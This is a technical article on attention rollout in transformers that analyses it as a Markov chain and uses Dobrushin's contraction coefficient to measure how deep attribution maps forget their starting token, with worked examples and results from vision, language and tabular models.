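# Attention rollout and relevance propagation as Markov chains: how deep attribution maps forget their starting point

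## Multiplying attention across layers and three kinds of forgetting

Attention rollout estimates how much each part of a transformer's input contributed to a given part of its output. Each layer of a transformer computes a table of attention weights, and rollout multiplies the tables from all the layers into one. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the method, and researchers still use it to draw heat maps over the words or image patches behind a prediction.

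The attention tables contain no negative numbers and each of their rows sums to one. Long products of such tables tend towards a table whose rows are all alike, and every output then gets the same heat map. Probability theory explains this effect in detail, because the same products describe Markov chains, which are random processes that move from state to state and may lose all trace of where they began.

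### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer splits its input into tokens. These are words or word fragments in text and small square patches in images, and in a table of measurements each variable can be a token. Each token starts with a vector of numbers, called its representation, and a stack of layers then updates all the vectors together. Small models commonly have 12 layers and mid-sized ones 24. Many classifiers add a class token, which doesn't represent any part of the input, and compute their prediction from its final vector.

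Attention is the only part of a layer in which tokens exchange information. For each token i, the layer computes a weight A_ij for every token j, then averages the tokens' vectors using those weights. With N tokens, the weights form an N × N attention matrix A. No entry is negative and every row sums to one, so A is row-stochastic. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrix. The model recomputes these matrices for every input.

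The layer adds the new average to the old vector, which bypasses the attention step unchanged through a path called the skip connection. A normalisation step and a small feed-forward network complete the layer, and both process each token separately.

The simplest heat map takes the class token's row from the last attention matrix and assigns its weights to the input tokens. In a deep model this puts the weights in the wrong place, because entry A_ij at layer 12 is a weight on the vector at position j after 11 layers, which by then is a blend of many tokens. For example, when a model has read "the key to the cabinets" and is about to choose between a singular and a plural verb, a heavy late weight on the position of "cabinets" may be a weight on information about "key" that attention moved there several layers earlier. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how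 transformers fail, calls this mixing the entanglement problem. In the small model that Abnar and Zuidema trained, the weights above the third layer were also almost uniform.

### Building the rollout matrix

Rollout traces the blending back to the input. It first averages each layer's H heads into one matrix, A = (A_1 + … + A_H)/H, which is row-stochastic because each head's matrix is.

If we ignore everything in a layer except attention and the skip connection, the layer turns the vectors V into V + AV = (I + A)V, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of I + A sums to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix and use ½I + ½A. More generally, the rollout factor of a layer is (1 − α)I + αA, where the mixing weight α is the share that goes to attention. Standard attention rollout sets α = 1/2, a convention that treats a token's old vector and the contribution of attention as equally important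 in every layer of every model.

The last step is to multiply. With F_ℓ for the factor of layer ℓ,

R = F_L F_(L−1) ⋯ F_2 F_1,

where layer L, the top one, stands leftmost and layer 1, nearest the input, stands rightmost. A product of row-stochastic matrices is row-stochastic too, so row i of R is a set of shares over the input tokens, and these shares are the heat map for output token i. For a classifier one reads the class token's row.

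This product leaves out much of the model. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, note that it omits the value and output projections, which transform the vectors that attention averages, as well as the normalisation steps and the feed-forward networks. They therefore treat R as a description of how attention moves shares among tokens, and do not call it a faithful explanation of the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates an older objection that quite different attention patterns can yield nearly the same prediction, so the output does not determine the attention weights.

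Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small scale. They trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. For 2,000 test sentences, they then scored every input token by blank-out, replacing the token with a placeholder for unknown words and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The class token's raw attention in the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores. The correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow, a companion method that computes a maximum flow through the same network of weights. With input gradients instead of blank-out scores, the correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for attention flow. On 100 examples from a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a pretrained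 language model, none of the three methods had a correlation above 0.14.

This was a reasonable but narrow case for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer alone reached 0.69 with blank-out, almost as much as all six layers of rollout, so rollout improved mainly on raw attention from late layers. Six layers is also shallow, and the loss of memory is likely to be worse in a product of more than six factors. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that in decoder models, where a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, both rollout and flow will lean towards the beginning of the text.

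### A random walk from the output to the input

Because R is a product of matrices, R_ij is a sum over all routes from token i in the top layer to token j in the input that pass through one token per layer. Each route contributes the product of the factor entries along it. Each row of each factor is a probability distribution, so this product is the probability that a random walk starting at token i takes that route, and R_ij is the probability that the walk ends at token j. The heat map for output i is therefore the distribution of the walk's endpoint.

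At each layer, the walk moves down to the same token with probability 1/2, which is the skip connection's half of the factor. Otherwise, it picks one of the layer's heads at random and draws the next token from the current token's row in that head's matrix. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* that averaging the heads amounts to this mixture of walks. Over 12 layers, the walk takes six attention steps on average, and only one walk in 4,096 takes none. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) split the rollout matrix into one part for each number of attention steps, from zero to L.

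A process of this sort is a Markov chain. It moves among a finite set of states, here the tokens, and the probabilities for its next move depend only on its current state. Row i of the transition matrix P gives the distribution of the next state when the current state is i. If the row vector μ is the distribution of the chain's starting state, then μPᵗ is the distribution of its state after t steps.

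In the textbook case, P is the same at every step. A distribution π is stationary if πP = π, meaning that another step leaves it unchanged. If every state can eventually reach every other and the chain is not locked into a cycle of fixed length, there is exactly one stationary distribution. All rows of Pᵗ approach it as t grows, so the influence of the starting state fades. Erel and colleagues apply this theory to single attention matrices. They use the same matrix A at every step of the walk and take the stationary distribution as a measure of each token's overall importance. They also show that mixing A with the identity doesn't change the stationary distribution, since π(½I + ½A) = ½π + ½π = π. The extra chance of staying put normally only slows convergence.

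In rollout, unlike the textbook case, each layer has its own attention matrix and hence its own stationary distribution. A walk that had settled into the stationary distribution of layer 12 would drift out of it on the step through layer 11. The walk can still forget its start, in the sense that two walks that begin in different places come to have the same distribution, although that distribution may keep changing from step to step. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga (2010) call this merging in *Merging and stability for time inhomogeneous finite Markov chains*; others call it weak ergodicity. For rollout, this means that the rows of R grow alike and approach a common row v, which is a distribution over input tokens. At any finite depth the rows still differ a little, and Biccari and colleagues use their average in place of v, dividing the column sums of R by the number of tokens.

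The common row need not be a stationary distribution. Suppose every row of R equals v, and add a layer with factor F on top. Each row of FR is a weighted average of rows equal to v, so it is also v. If the layer is instead added at the bottom, nearest the input, every row becomes vF, which generally differs from v and equals it only if v is stationary for F.

*On Backward Product of Stochastic Matrices* (Touri and Nedić, 2011) describes the same product using a group of people who repeatedly revise their opinions. At each meeting, everyone adopts a weighted average of the opinions held at the previous meeting. If the product of the weight matrices tends to a matrix with identical rows, the group reaches a consensus, and the common row gives the weight of each person's original opinion in that consensus. If we replace the people with tokens, this is rollout computed from the input upwards,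 and the random walk is the same computation from the top down.

### Three things a map can lose

A deep attribution map can be uninformative in three different ways, and writers often run them together.

The attribution map may no longer depend on the output token where the chain starts. All rows of R are then equal, so every output token has the same map, and so does any weighted average over output tokens. The theory of merging describes this kind of forgetting, which is usually measured by Dobrushin's contraction coefficient, the largest distance between any two rows.

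A well-known complaint about rollout describes a problem that resembles this kind of loss but has a different cause. Mondal and Jagtap report that in vision models rollout gives noisy maps that are the same for every class. If a picture contains two dogs, for example, it may highlight both when the prediction concerns only one. They attribute this to rollout's neglect of skip connections and nonlinear steps. The claim about skip connections is hard to reconcile with the identity matrix in every rollout factor, and there is a simpler reason the maps don't depend on the class. The walk starts at the class token whichever class one wants to explain, and the class appears nowhere in the product, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" would be identical even in a model with a single layer. Relevance propagation methods start from the score of a chosen class, so they begin with a distinction between classes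 that they could then lose as they move down through the layers.

The map may also stop depending on the later layers. Suppose the lower layers by themselves multiply to a matrix S whose rows are nearly alike. Adding layers on top multiplies S on the left to give R, so each entry of R is a weighted average of the entries in the same column of S. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga point out that the largest entry in a column of such a product can therefore never rise, and the smallest can never fall. If the entries in the third column of S lie between 0.30 and 0.32, so do those in the third column of R, whatever the tokens attend to in the remaining layers. The lower layers alone have fixed that column of the heat map to within 0.02.

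If a product does not depend on its later layers in this way, it has also forgotten its start, because equal rows in S give equal rows in R. But a product can forget its start and still depend on its later layers. Suppose the lower 12 layers of a 24-layer model leave every token where it is (A = I) and the upper 12 mix the tokens thoroughly. The rows of R are then alike, so the start is forgotten, but the upper layers alone determine what the common row is.

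Lastly, the map may no longer depend on the input, so that two different sentences or images produce the same R. Merging does not imply this. Attention weights come from the tokens' own vectors, so A is a function A(x) of the input x, and so are R and the common row. Biccari and colleagues stress that the attention matrices a model actually produces determine the common row, and that equal rows leave its shape open. It may be uniform, or it may put all its weight on one token. A map that doesn't depend on the input need not have merged either. If every layer had A = I for every input, R would always be I, with every start perfectly preserved.

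Diffuseness is a separate fault from forgetting. A map can be diffuse and still differ from one output to the next, or be sharp even though it has forgotten its starting point. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) attributes diffuse maps in deep decoder models to rollout's sum over all routes, which accumulates many weak contributions.

### A two-token example

Two tokens are enough to separate the loss of the start from the loss of the input. Let input x produce the attention matrix

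A = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]]

at every layer, and let another input x′ produce [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]] at every layer. With α = 1/2 the rollout factor for x is [[0.95, 0.05], [0.10, 0.90]], and for x′ it is [[0.90, 0.10], [0.05, 0.95]].

The two rows of the factor for x differ by 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 in the first column and by −0.85 in the second. Each further layer multiplies this difference by 0.85, so after L layers the rows of R differ by 0.85^L. For x′ the rows of the factor differ by 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the difference shrinks at the same rate.

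Because all layers are the same here, the common row is also a stationary distribution, so as much probability must flow from token 1 to token 2 as flows back. For x, this means 0.05 v₁ = 0.10 v₂, which gives v = (2/3, 1/3). For x′, it means 0.10 v₁ = 0.05 v₂, which gives v = (1/3, 2/3).

The table shows the share of the first input token in the rollout map. The second token has the rest.

| Layers | x, start at token 1 | x, start at token 2 | x′, start at token 1 | x′, start at token 2 | Difference between starts |
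|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.850 |
| 6 | 0.792 | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.208 | 0.377 |
| 12 | 0.714 | 0.572 | 0.428 | 0.286 | 0.142 |
| 24 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.327 | 0.020 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

After 24 layers, the map depends very little on the choice of output token but a good deal on the input. The first token gets about two thirds of the map for x and about one third for x′. Starting from output token 1, the maps for x and x′ differ by 0.05 after one layer, when the starting token still dominates both, and by 0.33 after 24 layers.

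In a 24-layer stack, changing the lower 12 layers affects the first token's share much more than changing the upper 12. When all 24 layers use the matrix of x, the share is 0.67 for a walk from token 1 and 0.65 for a walk from token 2. Switching the upper 12 layers to the matrix of x′ lowers these shares only to 0.63 and 0.61, while switching the lower 12 instead lowers them to 0.39 and 0.37. In both mixed stacks, the shares for the two starting tokens differ by 0.02.

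In trained language models, maps can also grow alike across inputs, for a reason that the two-token model leaves out. Liang and colleagues fed different texts to several models, including Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B, and found much the same rollout pattern for each text, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. In Llama, one of these is the marker that opens every text. Such tokens are called attention sinks, and they receive a large share of attention from many other tokens, whatever the text is about. A walk is pulled toward the sinks at every attention step, so the more steps it takes, the more chances it has to end on one. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues found the least concentration in maps built from a single attention step, more in maps built from two, and the most in the full rollout.

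Rollout maps of different texts are not completely alike. Liang and colleagues also trained an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from, using maps from some language models, and tested it on maps from others. On Qwen2-1.5B, it identified the right text 27.9% of the time from rollout maps and 76.5% from maps built from exactly three attention steps. Because the training and test maps came from different language models, the low figure for rollout reflects differences between models as well as similarity between the maps of different texts.

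## Measuring how far a product has forgotten its start

In the two-token example, the difference between the two rows of R measured how much the map still depended on the start. In a real model, R has hundreds of rows, and the attention matrix changes from layer to layer. We therefore use Dobrushin's contraction coefficient, κ, which works for any number of rows and which we can follow through a product of different matrices.

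### Row distance and row overlap

The total-variation distance between two distributions p and q is half the sum of their absolute differences, ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|. It equals the share of probability one would have to move to turn p into q. Identical distributions are at distance 0, and distributions with no token in common are at distance 1. The contraction coefficient of a row-stochastic matrix P is the largest distance between any two of its rows:

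κ(P) = max over i, k of ½ Σ_j |P_ij − P_kj|.

For any two numbers, |a − b| = a + b − 2 min(a, b). Since every row sums to one, adding this up over the columns gives an equivalent form:

κ(P) = 1 − min over i, k of Σ_j min(P_ij, P_kj).

The sum in this formula is the overlap of rows i and k, the probability they have in common. *Support Topology and Gradient Mixing in Sinkhorn Layers* (2026) notes that κ is therefore below 1 exactly when every pair of rows has some overlap.

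Take three tokens with the attention matrix

A = [[0.6, 0.3, 0.1], [0.5, 0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.4, 0.4]].

Row 2 is at distance 0.3 from each of the other rows, and rows 1 and 3 are at distance 0.4 from each other, so κ(A) = 0.4. The overlap of rows 1 and 3 is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, which also gives κ(A) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The overlap of two rows is also the highest probability with which two random walks, standing on the corresponding tokens, can be made to land on the same token at the next step. We can choose how the walks' random draws depend on each other, as long as each walk on its own still follows its row of the matrix. This result is classical for two distributions, and *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures* (Makur and Singh, 2023) extends it to many. With the matrix above, we can make two walks meet at the next step with probability at least 0.6, wherever they stand. After that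 they can take the same route down to the input.

### Why the coefficients multiply

This gives a short proof of the most useful property of κ. At layer ℓ, two walks that have not yet met fail to meet with probability at most κ(F_ℓ), whatever happened in the layers above. The probability that they never meet is therefore at most the product of these numbers. Walks that have met end on the same input token, so the distributions of their endpoints can differ by no more than the probability of never meeting. Hence

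κ(F_L ⋯ F_1) ≤ κ(F_L) × ⋯ × κ(F_1).

No coefficient exceeds 1, so another layer can never raise κ(R).

There is also an algebraic proof, which follows the computation from the input upwards. Let x be a vector with one number per token, and let its spread be the difference between its largest and smallest entries. Multiplying by P replaces each entry with a weighted average of all the entries. When we subtract one of these averages from another, the weight that their rows share cancels. At most κ(P) of weight remains in each row, and two averages of the same numbers differ by at most the spread of those numbers. So the spread of Px is at most κ(P) times the spread of x. Biccari and colleagues write out this argument for rollout matrices.

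Gaubert and Qu (2013), in *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones*, recall that κ(P) is exactly the worst-case ratio between the spread after multiplication and the spread before it, so no smaller constant would work. The product rule follows because multiplying by Q and then by P leaves at most κ(P)κ(Q) times the original spread. Eigenvalues have no such product rule for matrices that differ from layer to layer. Gaubert and Qu also recall that κ(P) is the worst-case ratio for distances between starting distributions. If μ and ν are two distributions over output tokens, then μR and νR are at most κ(R) times as far apart as μ and ν. The bound therefore covers walks that start from a distribution of relevance as well as from a single token.

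Bengio and Frasconi had already applied the coefficient to credit assignment in *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models*. They studied hidden Markov models, in which a system moves among unobserved states and emits the data we see. Training passes credit for an output backwards through a product of transition matrices. As the rows of the product grow alike, every earlier state receives the same credit, and the model cannot learn which of them mattered. In simulations with eight states, products of random matrices had nearly equal rows after four steps if every state could reach every other directly. The rows grew alike more slowly when the matrices had more zeros, and never became fully alike when the matrices moved the system around a fixed cycle.

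### How close the rows are to a common row

A small κ(R) means that any two maps are close to each other. Biccari and colleagues turn this into a statement about a single common map. Let v be the average of the N rows of R. Then for every row i,

Σ_j |R_ij − v_j| ≤ 2 ((N − 1)/N) κ(R).

R lies within 2((N − 1)/N)κ(R) of a matrix whose rows all equal v, where the distance between two matrices is the largest sum of absolute differences in any row. The proof uses the fact that row i minus v is the average of the N differences between row i and the rows of R. The difference between row i and itself is zero. Each of the other N − 1 has absolute values that sum to at most 2κ(R), since κ contains a factor of one half. The distance is also at least κ(R), so neither can be small while the other is large.

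Biccari and colleagues measured both quantities in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical variables. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers, three times at each depth. The mean κ was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.047 with 5, 0.0029 with 9 and 0.0000015 with 20. The largest summed difference between any row and v fell from 0.28 with 3 layers to 0.0000023 with 20.

These figures are κ values for the average of the rollout matrices over a test set, which can have a low κ even when the individual matrices have a high one. Suppose R is the 2 × 2 identity for one input and swaps the two tokens for another. Both matrices have κ = 1, but both rows of their average are (½, ½), so its κ is 0. The κ of the average is never greater than the mean κ over inputs, so the published values are lower bounds on the mean κ of individual maps, the ones users normally look at.

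A tolerance that looks small can be large compared with one token's share of a heat map. A vision transformer with 196 image patches and a class token has 197 tokens, so the average share is about 0.005. If κ(R) = 0.05, two maps can place 5% of their weight differently. If all of that 5% sits on one patch, the patch has about ten times the average share in one map and almost nothing in the other. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga distinguish merging in total variation from a stricter kind, in which the ratio of the two probabilities must approach 1 at every state, and give examples of chains that merge only in the weaker sense. A small κ(R) guarantees that two maps share most of their weight, but they may still rank the tokens with little weight differently.

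### The layers nearest the input fix the map

Let R_k be the product of the lowest k rollout factors and U the product of all the factors above them, so that R = U R_k. Row i of R is then a weighted average of the rows of R_k, with row i of U as the weights. Now replace every layer above the k-th, which changes U into some other row-stochastic matrix U′. The old and new versions of row i are two weighted averages of the same rows. By the rule for starting distributions,

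distance(row i of U R_k, row i of U′ R_k) ≤ κ(R_k) × distance(row i of U, row i of U′) ≤ κ(R_k).

Replacing all the upper layers therefore moves each row of the rollout matrix by at most κ(R_k). This holds for any attention matrices and any number of replacement layers, including none, so R_k alone gives every map to within κ(R_k). The previous section used the largest and smallest entries in each column to limit how far the upper layers could move a single entry, while this result limits how far they can move a whole row.

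In the 24-layer example with two tokens, the lower 12 layers had κ(R_12) = 0.142. Switching the upper 12 layers from the matrix of x to that of x′ changes the first row of U by 0.286 in total variation, so the first token's share changes by 0.142 × 0.286 = 0.041. This is the drop from 0.67 to 0.63 found earlier.

The result also holds for changes to the model. Attention in the first k layers depends only on the input and the weights of those layers, so changing the weights above them doesn't change R_k. If κ(R_k) = 0.02, replacing the weights in every layer above the k-th with random ones would probably ruin the prediction, but it would change the rollout map by at most 0.02.

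If the columns of every attention matrix also sum to one, so that each token receives as much attention as it gives, the common row is uniform whatever the details of the layers, and the lower layers have little effect on it. Touri and Nedić note that for such matrices the results about products that grow on the left also hold for products that grow on the right, because transposing the matrices turns one kind of product into the other. Attention matrices rarely have this balance, and those in models with attention sinks are far from it.

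One can compute κ(R_1), κ(R_2) and so on while building the product upwards from the input. The mixing depth is the first k at which κ(R_k) falls below the chosen tolerance. The remaining layers cannot change any map by more than that tolerance.

### From attention matrices to a mixing depth

If we know only how strongly each layer's attention mixes the tokens, we can still bound the mixing depth. Half of each rollout factor is the identity matrix, whose rows are all at distance 1 from each other, and the other half is A, whose rows are at most κ(A) apart. By the triangle inequality,

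κ(½I + ½A) ≤ (1 + κ(A))/2.

For a general mixing weight the bound is (1 − α) + ακ(A). With the product rule, Biccari and colleagues obtain

κ(R) ≤ the product over all layers of (1 + κ(A_ℓ))/2,

where A_ℓ is now the head-averaged attention matrix of layer ℓ. If κ(A_ℓ) has the same value c in every layer, the bound falls below 0.05 once L exceeds ln 0.05 / ln((1 + c)/2). The table gives the result for several values of c.

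| κ(A) in every layer | Bound on κ of one factor | Layers until the bound is below 0.05 | Bound after 12 layers | Bound after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.00000006 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 11 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 19 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 59 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The bound guarantees that a 12-layer model has forgotten its start to within 0.05 when κ(A) = 0.5, but it doesn't guarantee this even for 24 layers when κ(A) = 0.9.

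All these depths are upper bounds, and a product can forget its start much sooner. Suppose there are four tokens. In layer 1, tokens 1 and 2 attend only to each other, as do tokens 3 and 4. In layer 2, the pairs are 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. A walk at token 1 and a walk at token 4 have no next token in common in either layer, so both rollout factors have κ = 1 and the bound on the product is 1. But a walk through both layers ends on each of the four tokens with probability ¼, wherever it started, so the true κ(R) is 0.

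There is also a limit to how fast the bound can fall. Biccari and colleagues prove that with N tokens and α = 1/2, a single rollout factor always has κ of at least (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)), which is close to one half when N is large. So with 20 tokens or more, multiplying the layers' coefficients cannot establish a tolerance of 0.05 in fewer than five layers. In their age-prediction models, the measured κ was multiplied by about 0.50 with each additional layer between 3 and 20 layers. This is roughly the rate expected if the rows of each attention matrix were almost equal, although averaging over the test set may account for part of it.

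A rollout does not always forget its start as depth grows, even though κ(A) is below 1 in every layer. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never produces an exact zero, so any two rows of A share some probability. Bengio and Frasconi write that a coefficient below 1 at every step is enough to drive the coefficient of the product to zero, but this is not true in general. Suppose two tokens each give the other a share 1/(ℓ + 1)² of their attention in layer ℓ, which is a quarter in layer 1, a ninth in layer 2, and so on. The factor of layer ℓ then has κ = 1 − 1/(ℓ + 1)², and with two tokens the coefficients multiply exactly. After L layers κ(R) = (L + 2)/(2(L + 1)), which is 0.54 for 12 layers and never falls below 0.5.

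The conclusion does hold if all the coefficients stay below a fixed number less than 1. *Distributed Randomized Algorithms for the PageRank Computation* (2012) uses this condition to show that a randomised method for ranking web pages converges. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga give a weaker condition that fits attention sinks well. If every token gives at least a share s of its attention to the same token, any two rows overlap by at least s, so κ(A) ≤ 1 − s. The sink may be a different token in each layer. The start fades completely if the shares s_1, s_2, … of successive layers add up to infinity, which they do not in the example with two tokens. For a model of fixed depth, the size of the shares matters more than what happens in the limit. If a sink draws at least half of every token's attention in every layer, κ(A) ≤ 0.5 and the mixing depth is at most 11.

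### When the layer bound is exact

The gap between the bound and the true κ(R) can arise within a layer or when we multiply the layers together. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, determined when the bound for a single layer is exact. The answer concerns the pairs of tokens whose attention rows are furthest apart. The bound is exact if and only if at least one such pair i and j satisfies

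A_ii ≥ A_ji and A_jj ≥ A_ij,

so that each of the two tokens attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it.

The skip connection adds weight to entry i of row i and to entry j of row j. If row i already has the larger value in column i, and row j in column j, the added weight widens both differences by its full amount. Otherwise, some of it cancels a difference in the other direction. In the three-token matrix above, rows 1 and 3 are furthest apart. Since A_11 = 0.6 is larger than A_31 = 0.2, and A_33 = 0.4 is larger than A_13 = 0.1, the condition holds, so κ of the rollout factor is exactly (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7.

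The bound is uninformative when two tokens attend only to each other. The attention matrix is then [[0, 1], [1, 0]], with κ(A) = 1, so the layer bound is 1. But the rollout factor is [[½, ½], [½, ½]], with κ = 0. One layer therefore erases the start, although neither the skip connection nor the attention matrix would erase anything on its own.

Failures this large occur only when some attention weights are large. Rola shows that the gap is at most α times the total amount by which the two inequalities fail, and neither can fail by more than the value of a single entry of the attention matrix. These entries are usually small when attention is spread over hundreds of tokens. About three in four random matrices with 256 tokens fail the condition, but at the median failure the bound overstates ½κ(A), the part of κ that comes from attention, by only 0.5%.

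Rola then tested trained models. The image models were DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images, and DeiT-B and ViT-B/16, trained on labelled ones. The language models were RoBERTa and DistilBERT, in which every token can attend to the whole text. Rola also trained FT-Transformer, a model for tabular data, on California house prices and the Higgs particle-physics dataset. Each pretrained model received 512 images or 512 passages of text. For every input and layer, Rola averaged the heads and checked the condition, once with all tokens and once with only the content tokens (patches, words or table columns). The table shows how often the condition held.

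| Model | Content tokens only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 100% | 91.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 99.9% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 99.98% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2-B without registers | 99.95% | 97.4% |
| DeiT-B | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.7% | 89.7% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 96.8% |
| FT-Transformer, California, 3 blocks | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| FT-Transformer, California, 6 blocks | 11.3% | 9.8% |
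| FT-Transformer, Higgs, 3 blocks | 44.4% | 32.3% |

Purely random matrices satisfy the condition in 24–30% of cases. Adding a sink and extra attention from each token to itself, two common features of trained attention, raises this to 58–63%. The near-perfect scores of DINOv2 and the language models therefore come from some property of their attention that Rola could not identify.

Special tokens account for nearly all the failures in DINOv2 and the language models. These tokens are the class token, the separators that mark where a text begins and ends, and the registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't represent any part of the image. With all tokens included, the condition fails at layer 1 of the three DINOv2 models with registers for nearly every image. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT together, leaving out the two special tokens of each passage removes 713 of 732 failures. An attention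 sink could produce this pattern, because other tokens may attend to the sink more strongly than it attends to itself. In DeiT-B and ViT-B/16, the failures occur among the patches in the later layers.

The right-hand column is the relevant one for standard rollout. To test content tokens alone, Rola deleted the special tokens from each attention matrix and rescaled the remaining rows to sum to one, which produces a different Markov chain. Most failures among content tokens are small. At the median failure, the bound overstates the attention part of κ by 1.6% in DeiT-B and 3.7% in ViT-B/16. The median overstatement rises to 23–38% for FT-Transformer on the California data, where there are only eight columns and individual attention weights are large, so those layers mix considerably more than the bound implies.

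A single special token can also raise κ, since κ depends only on the most distant pair of rows. Rola examined DINOv2's attention matrices after averaging them over heads and images. In about half the layers, the token that contributed most to κ was a register or the class token, and leaving it out lowered κ by as much as 0.16. In the remaining layers, leaving out any single token changed κ by no more than a few thousandths. A user who wants to compare the maps of image patches should take the largest distance over the patch rows of R alone, because a single unusual register could otherwise make the patch maps look more distinct than they are.

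### How loose the bounds are in trained models

In DINOv2, the layer bound on patch tokens is exact in all but 10 of 24,576 cases, so almost none of the large remaining gap can come from that step. Rola computed the product bound for each of the 512 images and compared its mean with κ of the average rollout matrix.

| Model | Layers | Mean bound | Measured κ | Bound divided by measured κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
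| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.44 | 0.093 | 4.7 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.36 | 0.075 | 4.8 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.065 | 0.0022 | 30 |

Part of the gap comes from multiplying the coefficients. Each κ describes the worst pair of tokens in its own layer, and the product equals the true value only if the difference that survives one layer falls on the worst pair of the next, which it usually does not. In the four-token example, the first step from the top always left the two walks where the second step could bring them together completely. The rest of the gap comes from averaging over images, which lowers the measured κ as it did in the age-prediction models.

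Rola's figures limit the possible values of κ for a typical single image, although they do not separate the two parts. The mean κ of the individual rollout matrices must lie between the measured value and the mean bound. For DINOv2-L the range is 0.0022 to 0.065, so its maps have lost most of their dependence on the starting patch. The model's own representations need not have collapsed, because rollout leaves out much of the computation. For DINOv2-S the range is 0.093 to 0.44, so individual maps may still depend substantially on the starting patch.

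Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga had warned that coefficients of this kind mostly capture behaviour in the limit and suit quantitative work poorly. The warning applies with more force to an even simpler bound, which uses only the smallest entry of the attention matrix. If every entry of A is at least ε, each of the N columns adds at least ε to the overlap of any two rows, and so

κ(A) ≤ 1 − Nε.

This is the classical Doeblin bound. Some proofs about infinitely deep networks rely on such an ε. For example, *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2023) studies networks in which each node of a graph attends to its neighbours. Transformers are the case in which every node is a neighbour of every other. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, a single positive ε lies below all the attention weights between neighbours in all layers. It then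 uses this bound to prove that the node representations converge to a common vector at an exponential rate. The proof works for any positive ε, however small.

A tight bound on κ matters a great deal for a model with a dozen layers, and 1 − Nε is loose because it treats every column's minimum as if it were the smallest entry in the whole matrix. Adding up the actual column minima gives a better bound. This sum is called the Doeblin coefficient, and Makur and Singh list the known result that κ is at most one minus it. In the three-token matrix, the column minima are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.6, while the smallest entry alone gives 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. The true κ is 0.4, because rows 1 and 3 overlap by more than the sum of the column minima, which may come from different rows. If every layer had this matrix, the mixing depth for a tolerance of 0.05 would be at most 9 layers using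 κ itself, 14 using the column minima and 19 using the smallest entry.

With many tokens the loss can be greater. If an image has 256 patches and the smallest attention weight is a tenth of the average, then Nε = 0.1. The bound is then 0.9, which corresponds to 59 layers, even if the rest of the matrix is almost uniform. Rola measured the loss in DINOv2 using attention matrices averaged over heads and images, which favours the bound because averaging raises entries close to zero. The smallest-entry bound still exceeded the true κ at every layer, by a factor of between 1.06 and 4.5. On average it was 24–41% too high per layer, and this error compounds with depth. An ε that held for every head and every image would be no larger, so the bound would be at least as loose.

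For a given model and input, we can compute κ(R) directly from the rollout matrix, so we don't need these bounds. With 197 tokens there are 19,306 pairs of rows, and comparing them all takes about 3.8 million subtractions, far less work than running the model. The bounds are useful for reasoning about models we have not run. A small product of layer coefficients proves that the rollout has forgotten its start, but a large product is inconclusive.

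## When a spectral gap can be used and when it misleads

Textbooks usually use the spectral gap to measure how fast a Markov chain forgets its starting point. The gap is one minus the second-largest absolute value among the transition matrix's eigenvalues. It works well for a walk that uses the same matrix at every step, but it can be badly wrong for a rollout walk, which uses a different matrix in each layer.

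### The same matrix at every step

Every row-stochastic matrix P has the eigenvalue 1, because averaging equal numbers leaves them unchanged. The next largest eigenvalue in modulus is written λ2. Rola cites a classical result, due to Seneta, that |λ2| ≤ κ(P). The bound holds because P multiplies the spread of the eigenvector for λ2 by exactly |λ2|, and κ(P) is the largest such factor over all vectors. The eigenvalues of Pᵗ are the t-th powers of those of P, so |λ2|ᵗ ≤ κ(Pᵗ) as well. A small spectral gap therefore proves that the chain forgets its starting point slowly.

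To prove that a chain forgets quickly we need a further condition. A chain is reversible if, in its stationary distribution π, as much probability flows from i to j as from j to i, so that π_i P_ij = π_j P_ji for every pair. Multiplying each entry P_ij by √(π_i/π_j) then gives a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues. At every step, a symmetric matrix shrinks all vectors perpendicular to its leading eigenvector by a factor of |λ2| or less. Converting these lengths into total-variation distances costs a constant factor, and the result is

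|λ2|ᵗ ≤ κ(Pᵗ) ≤ |λ2|ᵗ / √(2π_min),

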